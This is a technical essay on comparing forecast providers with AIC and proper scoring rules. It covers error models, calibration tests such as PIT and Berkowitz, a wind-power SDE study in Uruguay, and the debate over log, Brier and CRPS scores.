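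The formula does not include the correlation between the providers' errors, so it cannot account for errors that cancel. It measures the support for each forecast as the single best one, and *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) notes that weights of this kind concentrate on one model as data accumulate. Adding the regression on both providers to the candidates solves this problem. In this example, the regression beats A alone by about 14.6 nats over a year, so it would receive nearly all the Akaike weight, and its coefficients would determine how much to use each provider.

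Estimating those coefficients also introduces error. Studies have repeatedly found that a simple average matches or beats weights that should in theory be better, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Smith and Wallis's explanation that when the best weights are nearly equal, the error in estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using them.

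Whether adding B helps also depends on the sample size. For two unbiased providers with normal errors, estimating one weight from n past forecasts multiplies the expected squared error of the combination by about 1 + 1/(n − 2). With 365 forecasts the increase is 0.3%, much smaller than the 7.7% gain from adding B. With 11 annual forecasts it is 11%, which exceeds the gain, so the analyst would do better to use A alone.

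A compromise is to weight each provider by the inverse of its mean squared error and ignore the correlation. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that early studies found this worked better than estimating the correlations. In the example, this method gives B a weight of 0.36 and lowers the error variance by 5.3%, about two-thirds of the largest possible reduction. A simple average would raise the variance by 2.8%, because B's errors are too large for equal weights.

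## What a difference in AIC between two providers measures

A regression on both providers' forecasts shows whether the second adds information to the first. For a simpler comparison, someone who has to choose a single provider may fit the same kind of error model to each provider's errors and subtract one AIC from the other. The size and even the sign of the difference depend on the error model, the number of forecasts and the time step over which the likelihood is computed.

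### The penalties cancel

When an analyst fits the same kind of error model to n errors from each of providers A and B, for the same outcomes on the same scale, the penalties cancel, as noted earlier. That leaves

AIC(B) − AIC(A) = BIC(B) − BIC(A) = 2(log L̂(A) − log L̂(B))

If provider B's AIC minus provider A's is positive, the comparison favours A. Both providers have the same number of fitted parameters, so the penalty terms cancel, as does the small-sample correction in AICc. AIC and BIC therefore give the same ranking and the same gap, and reporting both adds nothing. The dispute over how heavily to penalise a parameter doesn't affect this comparison.

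Overfitting improves both providers' apparent fit by about the same amount, so its effect also largely cancels in the difference in AIC. Dividing that difference by 2n gives the difference in mean log score per forecast.

The penalties don't cancel when the error models have different numbers of parameters. If we fit a normal distribution to A's errors and a Student t to B's, the extra parameter adds 2 points to B's AIC and, with 365 errors, 5.9 points to its BIC.

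### From log-likelihood to average error

For a normal error model with mean zero, the fitted variance is the mean squared error (MSE). Minus twice the maximised log-likelihood is then n + n ln(2π MSE), the form that *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging*, an econometrics textbook chapter, uses for both criteria. Subtracting one provider's value from the other's leaves

gap = n ln(MSE(B) / MSE(A))

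The Laplace distribution with centre zero has the density exp(−|e|/b)/(2b), where b sets the scale. Its log-likelihood is

log L = −n ln(2b) − Σ|eᵢ|/b

This is highest when b equals the mean absolute error (MAE), and the maximum is −n(ln(2 MAE) + 1). The gap under Laplace errors is therefore

gap = 2n ln(MAE(B) / MAE(A))

The lecture notes *Relationship between Error, Loss Function and Maximum Likelihood* make the same connection for regression, where minimising the mean absolute error is the same as maximising the likelihood under Laplace errors.

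With normal errors, the AIC difference between providers B and A is 2n times the logarithm of the ratio of B's root mean squared error (RMSE) to A's. With Laplace errors, the formula is the same except that the mean absolute error (MAE) replaces the RMSE.

The gap grows with the number of forecasts, n, so it is a poor measure of how much better one provider is. If B's typical error is 1% larger than A's, the gap is 7 points after a year of daily forecasts and 73 after ten years. With 365 forecasts, a provider whose typical error is only 1.4% larger falls more than 10 points behind, which means essentially no support on Burnham and Anderson's scale. The ratio of typical errors is exp(gap/2n), so a reader needs to know n to calculate it from a published gap.

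If the analyst sets σ in advance instead of fitting it, the AIC gap between providers A and B under normal errors is n(MSE(B) − MSE(A))/σ². AIC still ranks the providers by squared error, but the size of the gap depends on the chosen σ. For RMSEs of 2.0 °C and 2.1 °C over 365 days, the gap is 37 with σ at 2 °C and 150 with σ at 1 °C.

The other variation is to fit a bias as well as a spread, which can change the ranking. Suppose A is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 °C, but its forecasts are 1.5 °C too cold on average. Over 365 days, A's AIC is 116 lower with a zero-mean normal model, but B's is 77 lower with a fitted bias. The zero-mean comparison suits someone who uses the forecasts as they arrive, while the one with a fitted bias suits someone who will correct them.

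### A ranking that reverses

The choice between normal and Laplace errors can reverse the ranking of two providers even when neither is biased. Suppose that over 365 days provider A has an RMSE of 2.0 °C and an MAE of 1.7 °C, while B has an RMSE of 2.1 °C and an MAE of 1.5 °C. If each error model has one fitted parameter, AIC favors A under normal errors because its RMSE is lower, and B under Laplace errors because its MAE is lower.

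| Error model | AIC of A | AIC of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for both | 1,543.8 | 1,579.4 | A leads by 36 |
| Laplace for both | 1,625.4 | 1,534.0 | B leads by 91 |
| The better of the two for each | 1,543.8 | 1,534.0 | B leads by 10 |

(Whether a lead of 36 points is convincing is a separate question, which depends on how much the daily differences vary.)

The two providers' errors are distributed differently. The ratio of MAE to RMSE is about 0.80 for normal errors and about 0.71 for Laplace errors. B's ratio is 0.71, so it makes many small errors and a few large ones. A's ratio is 0.85, so its errors are more even in size than normal errors.

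Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. The RMSE is optimal for normal errors and the MAE for Laplace errors, and other measures are better when the errors follow neither distribution. In this example, giving both providers the same error model puts one of them at a disadvantage. B's AIC is 45 points higher under the normal model than under the Laplace, and A's is 82 points higher under the Laplace than under the normal. B leads by 10 points when each provider has the model that fits its errors better, but A leads by 36 when both have the normal model, because that model fits B's errors badly.

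Using the better model for each provider removes that disadvantage only if the list contains a good model for each. Neither model on this list suits A, whose errors have lighter tails than the normal. The exponential power distribution replaces the square in the normal density with an exponent β that the analyst estimates. It is the Laplace when β = 1 and the normal when β = 2. If A's errors followed this distribution, their ratio of 0.85 would imply a β of about 5.3. Fitting it would lower A's AIC to about 1,507, including the penalty for the extra parameter. B's errors are already so close to Laplace that the extra parameter would not help B, so A would lead by 27.

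A single large error also raises AIC more under the normal model than under the Laplace. If one of A's errors had been 15 °C instead of zero, A's AIC would have been 52 points higher under the normal model, which is more than A's lead, and 17 points higher under the Laplace.

The error model that fits best need not match the user's loss function. If the loss rises with the square of the error, a user who acts directly on the point forecasts does better with A, whatever distribution the errors follow. The AIC of B's Laplace model instead measures how much probability density a user could have placed on the outcomes using B's forecasts.

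### Rankings of real weather providers

Published rankings also depend on the measure. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* compares six consumer weather providers at 1,108 locations from 2015 to 2018. AccuWeather came first on most measures and hosts the report on its website.

For temperature, the choice of measure made almost no difference. The six providers ranked in the same order for daily highs whether ForecastWatch used the mean absolute error or the share of forecasts within 3 °F of the actual high.

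For wind speed, AccuWeather had the lowest mean absolute error (3.37 km/h, compared with 4.31 for Foreca), but Foreca had the smallest average bias (0.30 km/h, compared with 0.74 for AccuWeather). With a Laplace error model centred on zero, AccuWeather's AIC would be 180 points lower than Foreca's for every 365 forecasts. Correcting Foreca's bias could lower its mean absolute error by at most 0.30 km/h, to 4.01, still well above AccuWeather's.

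The Weather Channel's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 4.77 km/h and a bias of 3.68 km/h, so most of the error may be a constant excess that a user could subtract. The published averages do not show where the provider would rank after that correction.

The rain forecasts provide a reversal between absolute and squared errors. ForecastWatch grouped them by stated probability into eleven bins, from 0% to 100%, and compared each bin with how often it rained. It then averaged the absolute differences across the bins. Taking the root mean square of the same differences instead, which ForecastWatch did not do, gives another order:

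| Provider | Average absolute difference (percentage points) | Root mean square difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AccuWeather | 8.58 | 10.1 |
| The Weather Channel | 8.72 | 10.2 |
| Weather Underground | 9.74 | 11.5 |
| Dark Sky | 9.83 | 10.7 |
| Intellicast | 9.83 | 11.4 |

Squaring the differences moves Weather Underground from third place to last because it gives large differences more weight. Weather Underground's stated probabilities were nearly perfect in the 80% and 90% bins but about 18 points too low in the 20% and 30% bins. Dark Sky moves up from a tie for last place to third because its differences were more even. Both columns give every bin the same weight, however many forecasts it contains, so weighting the bins by size might produce a third ranking.

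These data also show that a small difference in accuracy can produce a large AIC gap. For daily highs, AccuWeather's mean absolute error was 2.77 °F and The Weather Channel's was 2.81 °F, a difference of 1.4%. Four years of forecasts for five lead times at 1,108 locations come to about 8.1 million per provider. Under a Laplace model that treated them as independent, which they are not, the AIC gap would be about 232,000 points, even though the mean absolute errors differ by only 0.04 °F.

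### Whose uncertainty the likelihood includes

When the analyst fits an error model from the same family to each provider's point forecasts, the difference in AIC compares how well a user could have predicted the outcomes from those forecasts. If the providers issue density forecasts, the analyst can compute the likelihood from those instead. The analyst then fits no parameters, so k is zero for both providers, and the difference also reflects how well each provider judged its own uncertainty.

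Misjudging it can be expensive. If a provider with an RMSE of r issues normal densities with a standard deviation of s, its AIC exceeds the value at s = r by

n(ln(s²/r²) + r²/s² − 1)

Suppose that A, with its RMSE of 2.0 °C, states a σ of 1.6 °C, a fifth too small. Over 365 days this adds 42 points to A's score. If B correctly states a σ of 2.1 °C, B leads by 7 points on the densities as issued, but A leads by 36 once the analyst has fitted a normal error model to each. B's lead is relevant to someone who uses the issued densities directly in a decision, and A's lead to someone who will estimate the spread from a record of past errors.

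Refitting can also discard useful information. A provider may know that tomorrow is harder to forecast than today and issue a wider density for it, but an error model with constant σ gives both days the same spread. If B's stated spreads are correct and vary from day to day by 25% around their mean, they raise the log-likelihood by about 23 nats a year compared with a constant spread. That lowers B's AIC by about 46 points, which is more than A's lead of 36.

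The analyst can keep this information and still correct the overall level of the spread by multiplying each stated σ by a single factor fitted to the provider's errors. With one factor for each provider, k is 1 for both and the penalties cancel again. Comparing A's densities as issued with B's point forecasts after refitting would be misleading, because the analyst would have fitted an error model to B's errors but not to A's. The AIC penalty for B's fitted parameter would be only 2 points.

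### Three providers of wind power forecasts in Uruguay

*Quantifying Uncertainty with a Derivative Tracking SDE Model* uses AIC and BIC to compare providers directly. Its data are Uruguay's wind power production from April to December 2019, recorded every ten minutes, and hourly forecasts from three providers, A, B and C. Each day's forecasts start at 1 pm and cover 24 hours. The researchers divided production by the maximum installed capacity of 1,474 megawatts, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

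On many days, the grid operators ordered wind farms to reduce or stop production because supply exceeded demand. No weather forecast could have predicted production on those days, so the researchers removed them, leaving 147 of roughly 275 daily segments. They fitted the models to 73 non-adjacent segments and kept the other 74 for testing. Because the operators mostly cut production on windy nights, the comparison provides little evidence about the windiest conditions.

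The error models are stochastic differential equations (SDEs), which describe movement from moment to moment as a predictable drift plus random noise. Let X be production as a fraction of capacity, p the forecast and ṗ the rate at which the forecast is changing. Model 1, which comes from the earlier work of Elkantassi and colleagues, is

dX = −θ₀(X − p) dt + √(2αθ₀X(1 − X)) dW

The first term pulls production back towards the forecast at speed θ₀. The second adds noise, which vanishes when production is zero or at full capacity. Here dW is a small random shock and α controls its size.

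In Model 1, average production lags behind a rising forecast because it starts to rise only after a gap has opened between the two. For example, if the forecast rises steadily by 10% of capacity over six hours and the speed of return is 1.93 per day, average production rises by only about 2% of capacity in that time.

Model 2 removes the delay by adding the forecast's own movement to the drift:

dX = (ṗ − θₜ(X − p)) dt + √(2αθ₀X(1 − X)) dW

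If production starts at the forecast on average, its mean now equals the forecast at every later time. The speed θₜ usually equals θ₀, but it increases when the forecast moves quickly or comes close to zero or full capacity. This increase keeps X between 0 and 1. Both models have two fitted parameters, θ₀ and α.

Neither model has a simple formula for the density of the next reading, so the researchers approximated it in several ways. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance fit best. The table gives their results. AIC is negative because power is measured as a fraction of Uruguay's total wind capacity, and on that scale a density can exceed 1. The product αθ₀ is the diffusion coefficient, which sets the size of the random movements.

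| Model | Approximation | Provider | αθ₀ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | A, B and C | 0.105 | −58,226 | −58,211 |
| 1 | Shoji–Ozaki (local linearisation) | A, B and C | 0.104 | −58,226 | −58,211 |
| 1 | Beta | A | 0.104 | −58,286 | −58,271 |
| 1 | Beta | B | 0.104 | −58,288 | −58,273 |
| 1 | Beta | C | 0.104 | −58,286 | −58,271 |
| 2 | Beta | A | 0.097 | −73,700 | −73,685 |
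| 2 | Beta | B | 0.098 | −73,502 | −73,487 |
| 2 | Beta | C | 0.108 | −72,518 | −72,503 |

BIC is 15 higher than AIC in every row, so the two criteria give identical gaps between providers. Under Model 1, the providers are almost indistinguishable. Two of the three approximations give them all the same AIC, and the third puts B ahead by 2 points. Under Model 2, A leads B by 198 points and C by 1,182. The researchers describe A as the most accurate provider on this evidence.

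### Ten-minute steps, not day-ahead errors

The likelihood in this study is a product of densities, one for each ten-minute step. Each is the density of production at one reading, given the actual production ten minutes earlier. The providers issued their forecasts for a whole day, but the model starts afresh from the true production at every step. It also takes the error at 1 pm as given, so the first error of each day does not count at all. (The researchers later added a third parameter to model that error, but the AIC table does not include it.)

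This explains why the choice of provider hardly matters under Model 1. Suppose that θ₀ is 1.5 per day, production is at 30% of capacity, and the forecast is wrong by 10% of capacity. In ten minutes, the pull towards the forecast moves production by 0.1% of capacity, while the random movement has a standard deviation of 1.7%. Knowing the forecast then adds about 0.002 nats per step to the log-likelihood. Over 73 days of 144 steps each, or 10,512 steps, this adds up to 19 nats, or 38 points of AIC. The difference between two providers can only be part of this total.

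Model 2 also uses the slope of the forecast, so a provider scores better if its forecast rises and falls at the same times as production. The size of the remaining random movement takes the place of the mean squared error in the normal formula. For A and C, n ln(0.108/0.097) gives an AIC gap of 1,129, close to the 1,182 in the table. For A and B the formula gives 108 instead of 198, but rounding the coefficients to three decimals can shift either of the formula's results by about 100. Per step, A's lead is 0.056 nats over C and 0.009 over B.

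A large error in the level of a forecast raises the AIC much less. Suppose a provider predicts every rise and fall correctly but is always too high by 10% of capacity, or 147 megawatts. At A's fitted speed of 1.93 and 30% output, this would add only about 67 points to its AIC over the 73 days. The AIC gives such an error far less weight than a company would if it had to commit the day before to delivering a certain amount of power.

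The fitted models imply a day-ahead spread, because the noise accumulates while the drift limits it. For a constant forecast p, the study's equations give a variance that settles at αp(1 − p)/(1 + α). At p = 30%, the standard deviation is 10.0% of capacity for A, 11.6% for B and 12.3% for C. The order is the same as in the AIC table, but the figures are uncertain because the likelihood determines the product αθ₀ much better than α or θ₀ separately. For provider A, one search gave θ₀ = 1.93 and α = 0.050, and another gave θ₀ = 1.54 and α = 0.063, with the same product. The second pair implies a standard deviation of 11.2%, which removes most of A's advantage over B.

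To rank the providers on day-ahead accuracy, an analyst could use the density of production at a fixed lead time, say 12 hours, given only what was known when the forecast was issued. This would give one error per day at each lead time. If the true spreads for A and C were 10.0% and 12.3% of capacity, the normal formula would give A a lead of about 30 points over 73 days. That is about a fortieth of the 1,182 in the table, although the difference in accuracy is substantial.

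### A check on the table

Model 2's advantage over Model 1 is surprisingly large. For provider A it is 15,414 points, or 0.733 nats per step, so the density at the typical outcome is about twice as high under Model 2. But the models' fitted diffusion coefficients differ by only 7%, so their ten-minute densities should have almost the same width and height.

The following arithmetic is not in the study. For steps this short, the densities are nearly normal, so a smaller diffusion coefficient should improve the mean log density by half the logarithm of the ratio of the coefficients. The table compares this expected improvement with the reported advantage, using 10,512 steps.

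| Provider | Reported advantage of Model 2 (nats per step) | Half the log ratio of the coefficients | The same plus ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 0.035 | 0.728 |
| B | 0.724 | 0.030 | 0.723 |
| C | 0.677 | −0.019 | 0.674 |

The coefficients alone account for very little of the advantage, but adding ln 2 (about 0.693) reproduces it for all three providers. The remaining differences are about the size that rounding the coefficients could cause.

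An omitted scale factor would produce exactly this pattern. The beta distribution normally covers values from 0 to 1. A forecast error expressed as a fraction of capacity can range from −1 to 1, so the researchers stretched the distribution to about twice its width, which halves its density. Their formula for the log-likelihood correctly includes this factor. If the program that computed Model 2's values left it out, every log density would be too high by almost ln 2, and AIC would be too low by about 14,573 points.

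The level of the log-likelihoods also points to Model 2 instead of Model 1. A normal distribution with Model 1's mean log density would have a standard deviation of about 1.5% of capacity per step, which agrees with the model's diffusion coefficient at ordinary levels of production. Model 2's corresponds to 0.7%, but with its fitted coefficient, steps that small would be typical only if production were usually around 4% or 96% of capacity.

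This error is a possible explanation but has not been established. The two sets of values might differ for another reason, such as the number of steps used for each model, although the match with ln 2 would then be a coincidence. The table comes from the 2020 preprint. The journal version of *Quantifying Uncertainty with a Derivative Tracking SDE Model*, published in *Statistics and Computing* in August 2021, may include a corrected table and would be worth checking before relying on Model 2's advantage.

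If the factor is missing, Model 2's lead would shrink to 841 points for A and 641 for B, and Model 1 would be better by 341 points for C. The ranking of providers within Model 2 would not change, since the same constant would apply to all three.

### Would a flat forecast outrank provider C?

C's diffusion coefficient rises from 0.104 under Model 1 to 0.108 under Model 2. Ten-minute movements are apparently harder to predict using the slope of C's forecasts than ignoring it. C might therefore do worse than a forecast with no slope, such as the average production of earlier months.

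For a flat forecast away from zero and full capacity, Model 2 reduces to Model 1 with a constant p. Model 1's coefficient was 0.104 for all three providers, and the pull towards p has little effect in ten minutes, so a flat forecast would probably have a coefficient of about 0.104. The formula above would then put it roughly 400 points ahead of C, give or take 100 for rounding, but still behind A and B, whose coefficients are 0.097 and 0.098. Entering a flat forecast as a fourth provider would test this directly.

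C's forecasts could still be useful despite such a result. Suppose that production rises from 20% to 60% of capacity between 6 pm and 8 pm and then stays there, and that a provider predicts the same rise two hours late. The forecast has the wrong slope from 6 pm to 10 pm, because it stays flat during the actual rise and then rises after production has levelled off. A flat forecast has the wrong slope only for the two hours of the actual rise, so it is likely to do better under Model 2. But over the 24 hours from 1 pm, the late forecast has an RMSE of 9.4% of capacity, compared with 16.7% for the best possible flat forecast, set at 50% with hindsight.

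## Why a lower AIC does not show that a forecast is calibrated

A difference in AIC between two providers shows whose forecasts gave more probability density to the outcomes, but not whether either provider's stated probabilities are calibrated. No particular AIC value marks a calibrated forecast, because only differences in AIC are meaningful. If all the providers being compared understate their uncertainty, one of them still has the lowest AIC.

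A miscalibrated forecast can even have a lower AIC than a calibrated one, because likelihood also rewards information about the outcome.

### How a calibrated forecast can lose

Suppose an outcome varies around its long-run mean with a variance of 1, the sum of two independent normal parts with a variance of 0.5 each. Provider A knows neither part and issues the long-run distribution every day. A is calibrated, since its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, but its forecast is the same every day.

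Provider B knows the first part in advance and centres its forecast there. B's errors come only from the second part, so their variance is 0.5, but B states a variance of 0.25. If a normal forecast states a variance of s² and its errors have mean zero and variance v, the expected log score is

½ ln(2πs²) + v/(2s²)

| Forecast | Stated variance | Variance of the errors | Expected log score (nats) | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
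|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.419 | 90% |
| B as issued | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.226 | 75.5% |
| B with the correct spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.072 | 90% |

B scores better than A by 0.193 nats per forecast, so after a year of daily forecasts its AIC is 141 points lower. Yet about a quarter of outcomes fall outside B's 90% intervals, when only a tenth should.

The last row of the table makes it possible to split B's score. B's information is worth 0.347 nats, the difference between A's score and the score B would have with the correct spread. Understating the spread costs B 0.153 nats. In general,

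expected log score = U − I + M

U is the score from issuing the long-run distribution every time, and I is the most that the information in the provider's forecasts could lower that score. M is the penalty for miscalibration, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stated density and the true distribution of outcomes given that forecast. The AIC reflects only the total, U − I + M. B would still have a lower AIC than A unless B's 90% intervals contained fewer than about 69% of outcomes.

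Forecasts like A's are common. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe climatological forecasts in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a climatological forecaster with an ideal forecaster who knew the current state of the atmosphere. Both were calibrated, but the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were 41% wider, and its log score was 1.75, compared with 1.41 for the ideal forecaster.

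The same researchers also compared real forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. One method took the latest wind speed as its forecast and added its 19 most recent errors to form a distribution. Its 50% intervals contained 50.9% of outcomes, while those of an autoregressive model were too wide and contained 55.6%. Both methods were close to target at 90%. The autoregressive model nevertheless had the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), at 1.12 metres per second compared with 1.20 (lower is better). A third method, which also used readings from nearby weather towers, had the best score, 0.97, and its 50% intervals contained 51.2% of outcomes. Better information and good calibration can therefore occur together, but a forecast can also have one without the other.

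### What refitting the spread conceals

An analyst who fits a spread to each provider's errors before computing the AIC removes most of the penalty for miscalibration. In the example, refitting gives B a variance of about 0.5, so its refitted 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes and its lead over A grows from 141 points to 253. But a quarter of outcomes still fall outside the intervals that B itself issues.

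Becker and colleagues found that their intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts were calibrated. They built these intervals from past errors, so the result supports their method but doesn't show how well the Fund judges its own uncertainty. Refitting may still be the best way to use a provider's forecasts. Becker and colleagues cite several studies of economic surveys in which distributions based on past errors did at least as well as the probabilities the forecasters themselves stated.

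An analyst can use AIC to detect a misstated spread by comparing two versions of the same provider's forecasts. The first uses the densities as issued (k = 0), and the second multiplies every stated σ by a single fitted factor (k = 1). The second has the lower AIC if the factor raises the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat. For B, the factor is about 1.41 and raises it by about 56 nats over 365 forecasts. If the factor brings no improvement, the provider's spread is about right overall, but its forecasts may still be biased or have the wrong shape.

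### Direct checks

The simplest check of calibration is to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. If the forecasts are independent and calibrated, the coverage of 90% intervals over 365 days has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so B's 75.5% coverage would be clearly too low. Eleven annual forecasts are far too few to detect this reliably, because B's intervals would contain at least nine of the eleven outcomes 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a calibrated provider.

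Coverage checks only one or two levels of probability. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole distribution. For each forecast, the analyst computes

u = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome y. In the first section's example, the forecast was 20 °C with a σ of 2 °C and the outcome was 22 °C, so u is 0.84. If every forecast is the true distribution, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

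A histogram of these values can indicate what is wrong. A U shape often means the forecast distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope indicates bias. For provider B, the lowest and highest twentieths of the range would each contain 12% of the values instead of 5%.

Berkowitz's test, published in 2001, turns the PIT into a likelihood-ratio test. It converts each u into

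z = Φ⁻¹(u)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a normal forecast, z is simply the error divided by the stated σ. If one-step-ahead forecasts are ideal, the z values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The analyst fits

zₜ = a + ρzₜ₋₁ + sηₜ

with η standard normal, and tests whether a = 0, ρ = 0 and s = 1 all hold. A nonzero a indicates bias, an s above 1 indicates overconfidence, and a nonzero ρ means that one day's result helps to predict the next. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the three parameters. With ideal forecasts it exceeds 7.8 in only 5% of large samples. B's misstated spread alone would bring it to about 112 over 365 forecasts.

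This test has a fixed standard, unlike a comparison between providers, because the distribution of z is known when the forecasts are ideal. But it checks only the mean and variance of z and the correlation between neighbouring values, so a forecast with the right mean and variance but tails that are too light can pass. Bao and colleagues therefore replaced the normal distribution of η with a flexible one that includes the normal as a special case.

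Even ideal forecasts can have correlated z values when made more than one step ahead, because the periods they cover overlap. A nonzero ρ then doesn't indicate a fault, and the standard test rejects good forecasts too often. Pooling forecasts from many places causes similar problems.

Some studies report forecast rankings and calibration checks separately. *Estimating real-world probabilities* (2020) ranks density forecasts in finance by log score and CRPS, then uses Berkowitz's test and two other goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the forecasts are consistent with the outcomes.

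### Right on average, wrong on particular days

A forecast can pass these checks and still be unreliable on some kinds of day. Suppose temperature errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on stormy days, and one day in five is stormy. A provider that ignores the difference gives every forecast the same error distribution, the long-run mixture of the two. Its 90% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 2.37 °C. That interval contains 98% of outcomes on settled days and 57% on stormy days, which averages to 90% over all days. The PIT histogram is also flat, but anyone who needs the forecast mainly for storms would be badly misled.

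In an example Hamill published in 2001, every forecast is wrong but the histogram still looks flat. The true distribution has a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that changes from day to day. The forecast is equally likely to be centred 0.5 too high, centred 0.5 too low, or centred correctly but with a standard deviation of 1.3. These faults almost cancel, so when Gneiting and colleagues simulated this forecaster, the 50% intervals contained 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contained 89.5%.

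The problem does show up in the log score. Hamill's forecaster scored 1.52, compared with 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, a gap that would add about 75 points to the AIC over a year of daily forecasts. But no real analyst has an ideal forecaster to compare against.

Grouping the forecasts can reveal such faults without a reference. The 90% intervals contain 97% of outcomes for Hamill's forecasts with a stated standard deviation of 1.3, and 86% for the rest. An analyst can also group real forecasts by stated spread, season or weather type, but each group then contains fewer outcomes.

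Gneiting and colleagues propose another check, called marginal calibration, which requires the average of all the forecast distributions to match the observed frequencies of outcomes. Hamill's forecaster fails this check because the average forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 1.55, while the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41. Provider A passes, so the check cannot detect a lack of information.

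### Judging one forecast and comparing several

To judge a single density forecast, Bao and colleagues estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of its z values and the standard normal. To compare several forecasts, they use the log-likelihood of the outcomes themselves, so they don't have to estimate the distribution of z for each model. If the analyst also fitted the models by maximum likelihood, errors in the estimated parameters do not affect the comparison in large samples.

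They describe the two measures as asymptotically equivalent. This is true only if the model fitted to the z values uses all the information relevant to the outcome, and a model based on past z values may not. In the example of A and B, A's z values are independent and standard normal, so its measured divergence is zero. B's is 0.153, all of it due to miscalibration. A therefore ranks first on the PIT measure, while B ranks first on the log score. Relative to a forecaster who knows what B knows, A's divergence is 0.347, but this can't be detected from A's own record.

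Models can also be ranked when all of them fail a calibration test. Bao and colleagues' test rejected all 80 of their models on both stock indices they studied, with p-values of 0.015 or less. On the S&P 500, the model closest to passing was not the one with the best log score.

### The dispute over scoring rules

Choosing a provider by AIC also means weighting errors as the log score does, and forecasters disagree about which errors matter most. Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) makes the earlier argument against the Brier score with a different example, an event whose true probability is 10%. The Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 25%, and Jewson wants meteorologists to stop using the score.

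*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) gives the algebra behind this result. The expected Brier score equals the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, plus a constant that is the same for every forecast. The 0% forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points and the 25% forecast by 15, so the 0% forecast scores better. Jewson's intuition is instead about ratios, and the distance from 10% to zero is infinite on that scale. The disagreement does not require a forecast of exactly zero, because the log score ranks the 25% forecast above any forecast below about 2.3%.

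The right score depends on who uses the forecast. Suppose each user can pay a cost c to avoid a loss of 1, and pays whenever the stated probability exceeds c. With the 0% forecast, users whose cost is below 0.10 don't pay when they should, and with the 25% forecast, users whose cost is between 0.10 and 0.25 pay when they shouldn't. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these mistakes cost an average of 0.005 per user for the 0% forecast and 0.011 for the 25% forecast. The Brier score reflects this even spread of users. The log score gives much more weight to users who can protect themselves very cheaply against a large loss, for whom a false 0% is the worst mistake. Jewson restricts his argument to users who cannot specify their decisions in advance. Users who can should compare forecasts by the results of their decisions.

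For continuous outcomes, the main alternative to the log score is the CRPS, which Gneiting and Raftery suggested as a possible standard. Supporters of the CRPS object to how strongly the log score reacts to rare outcomes. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) cites the infinite penalty when an outcome given zero probability occurs, and *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) cites the sensitivity to outliers. When an outcome lies six standard deviations from the centre of a normal forecast instead of two, the log score rises from 2.9 to 18.9 nats, while the CRPS rises from 1.5 to 5.4 standard deviations.

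Machete replies that forecasters should not give zero probability to possible events. He cites Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event a small positive probability even if it has never occurred. He also values the log score for exposing overconfident forecasts.

This defence is more convincing for densities that a provider issued than for an AIC computed from point forecasts. With point forecasts, the analyst chose the error model, so a severe penalty for one extreme miss may reflect the thin tails of the normal distribution rather than anything the provider stated. An error model with heavier tails reduces this problem while keeping the log score.

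The log score and the CRPS can differ on whether overconfidence or excess caution is worse. In the first section's example, where the errors have a true standard deviation of 2 °C, the log score is better for a stated σ of 4 °C than for one of 1 °C. The CRPS reverses this order. Compared with stating the true 2 °C, stating 1 °C raises the expected CRPS by 0.09 °C and stating 4 °C raises it by 0.18 °C, so the overconfident forecast scores better. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that the log score's sensitivity to outliers can lead analysts to select models with larger variances, even when these are worse at most locations.

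It also finds that the CRPS is not fully robust to outliers, and that its dependence on scale is a separate problem. For a calibrated normal forecast, the expected CRPS is proportional to σ, so an average over many stations depends most on those where the weather is hardest to predict. Halving the correct σ, by contrast, worsens the expected log score by the same amount at every station.

Another argument for the log score is that it is local, meaning it ignores probability placed near the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, stresses this property. Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive, so a forecast gives equal probability to temperatures near 10 °C and near 20 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature turns out to be 15 °C, which the forecast made almost impossible, the CRPS is 2.2 °C. If it is 20 °C, one of the two most likely values,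 the CRPS is worse, at 2.6 °C. The log scores are 13.4 and 1.6 nats, so the log score ranks the two outcomes as most people would expect. Supporters of the CRPS can answer that 15 °C is not far from either peak, and that distance matters for many decisions.

Researchers and forecasting platforms still differ in which score they use. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) uses the log score as the broadest measure of density accuracy, but notes that some researchers prefer the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a competitor, uses the log score. Machete concludes that choosing a score means choosing which departures from the ideal forecast to prefer. He recommends the log score for drought forecasts because underestimating a rare drought could leave water companies unprepared.

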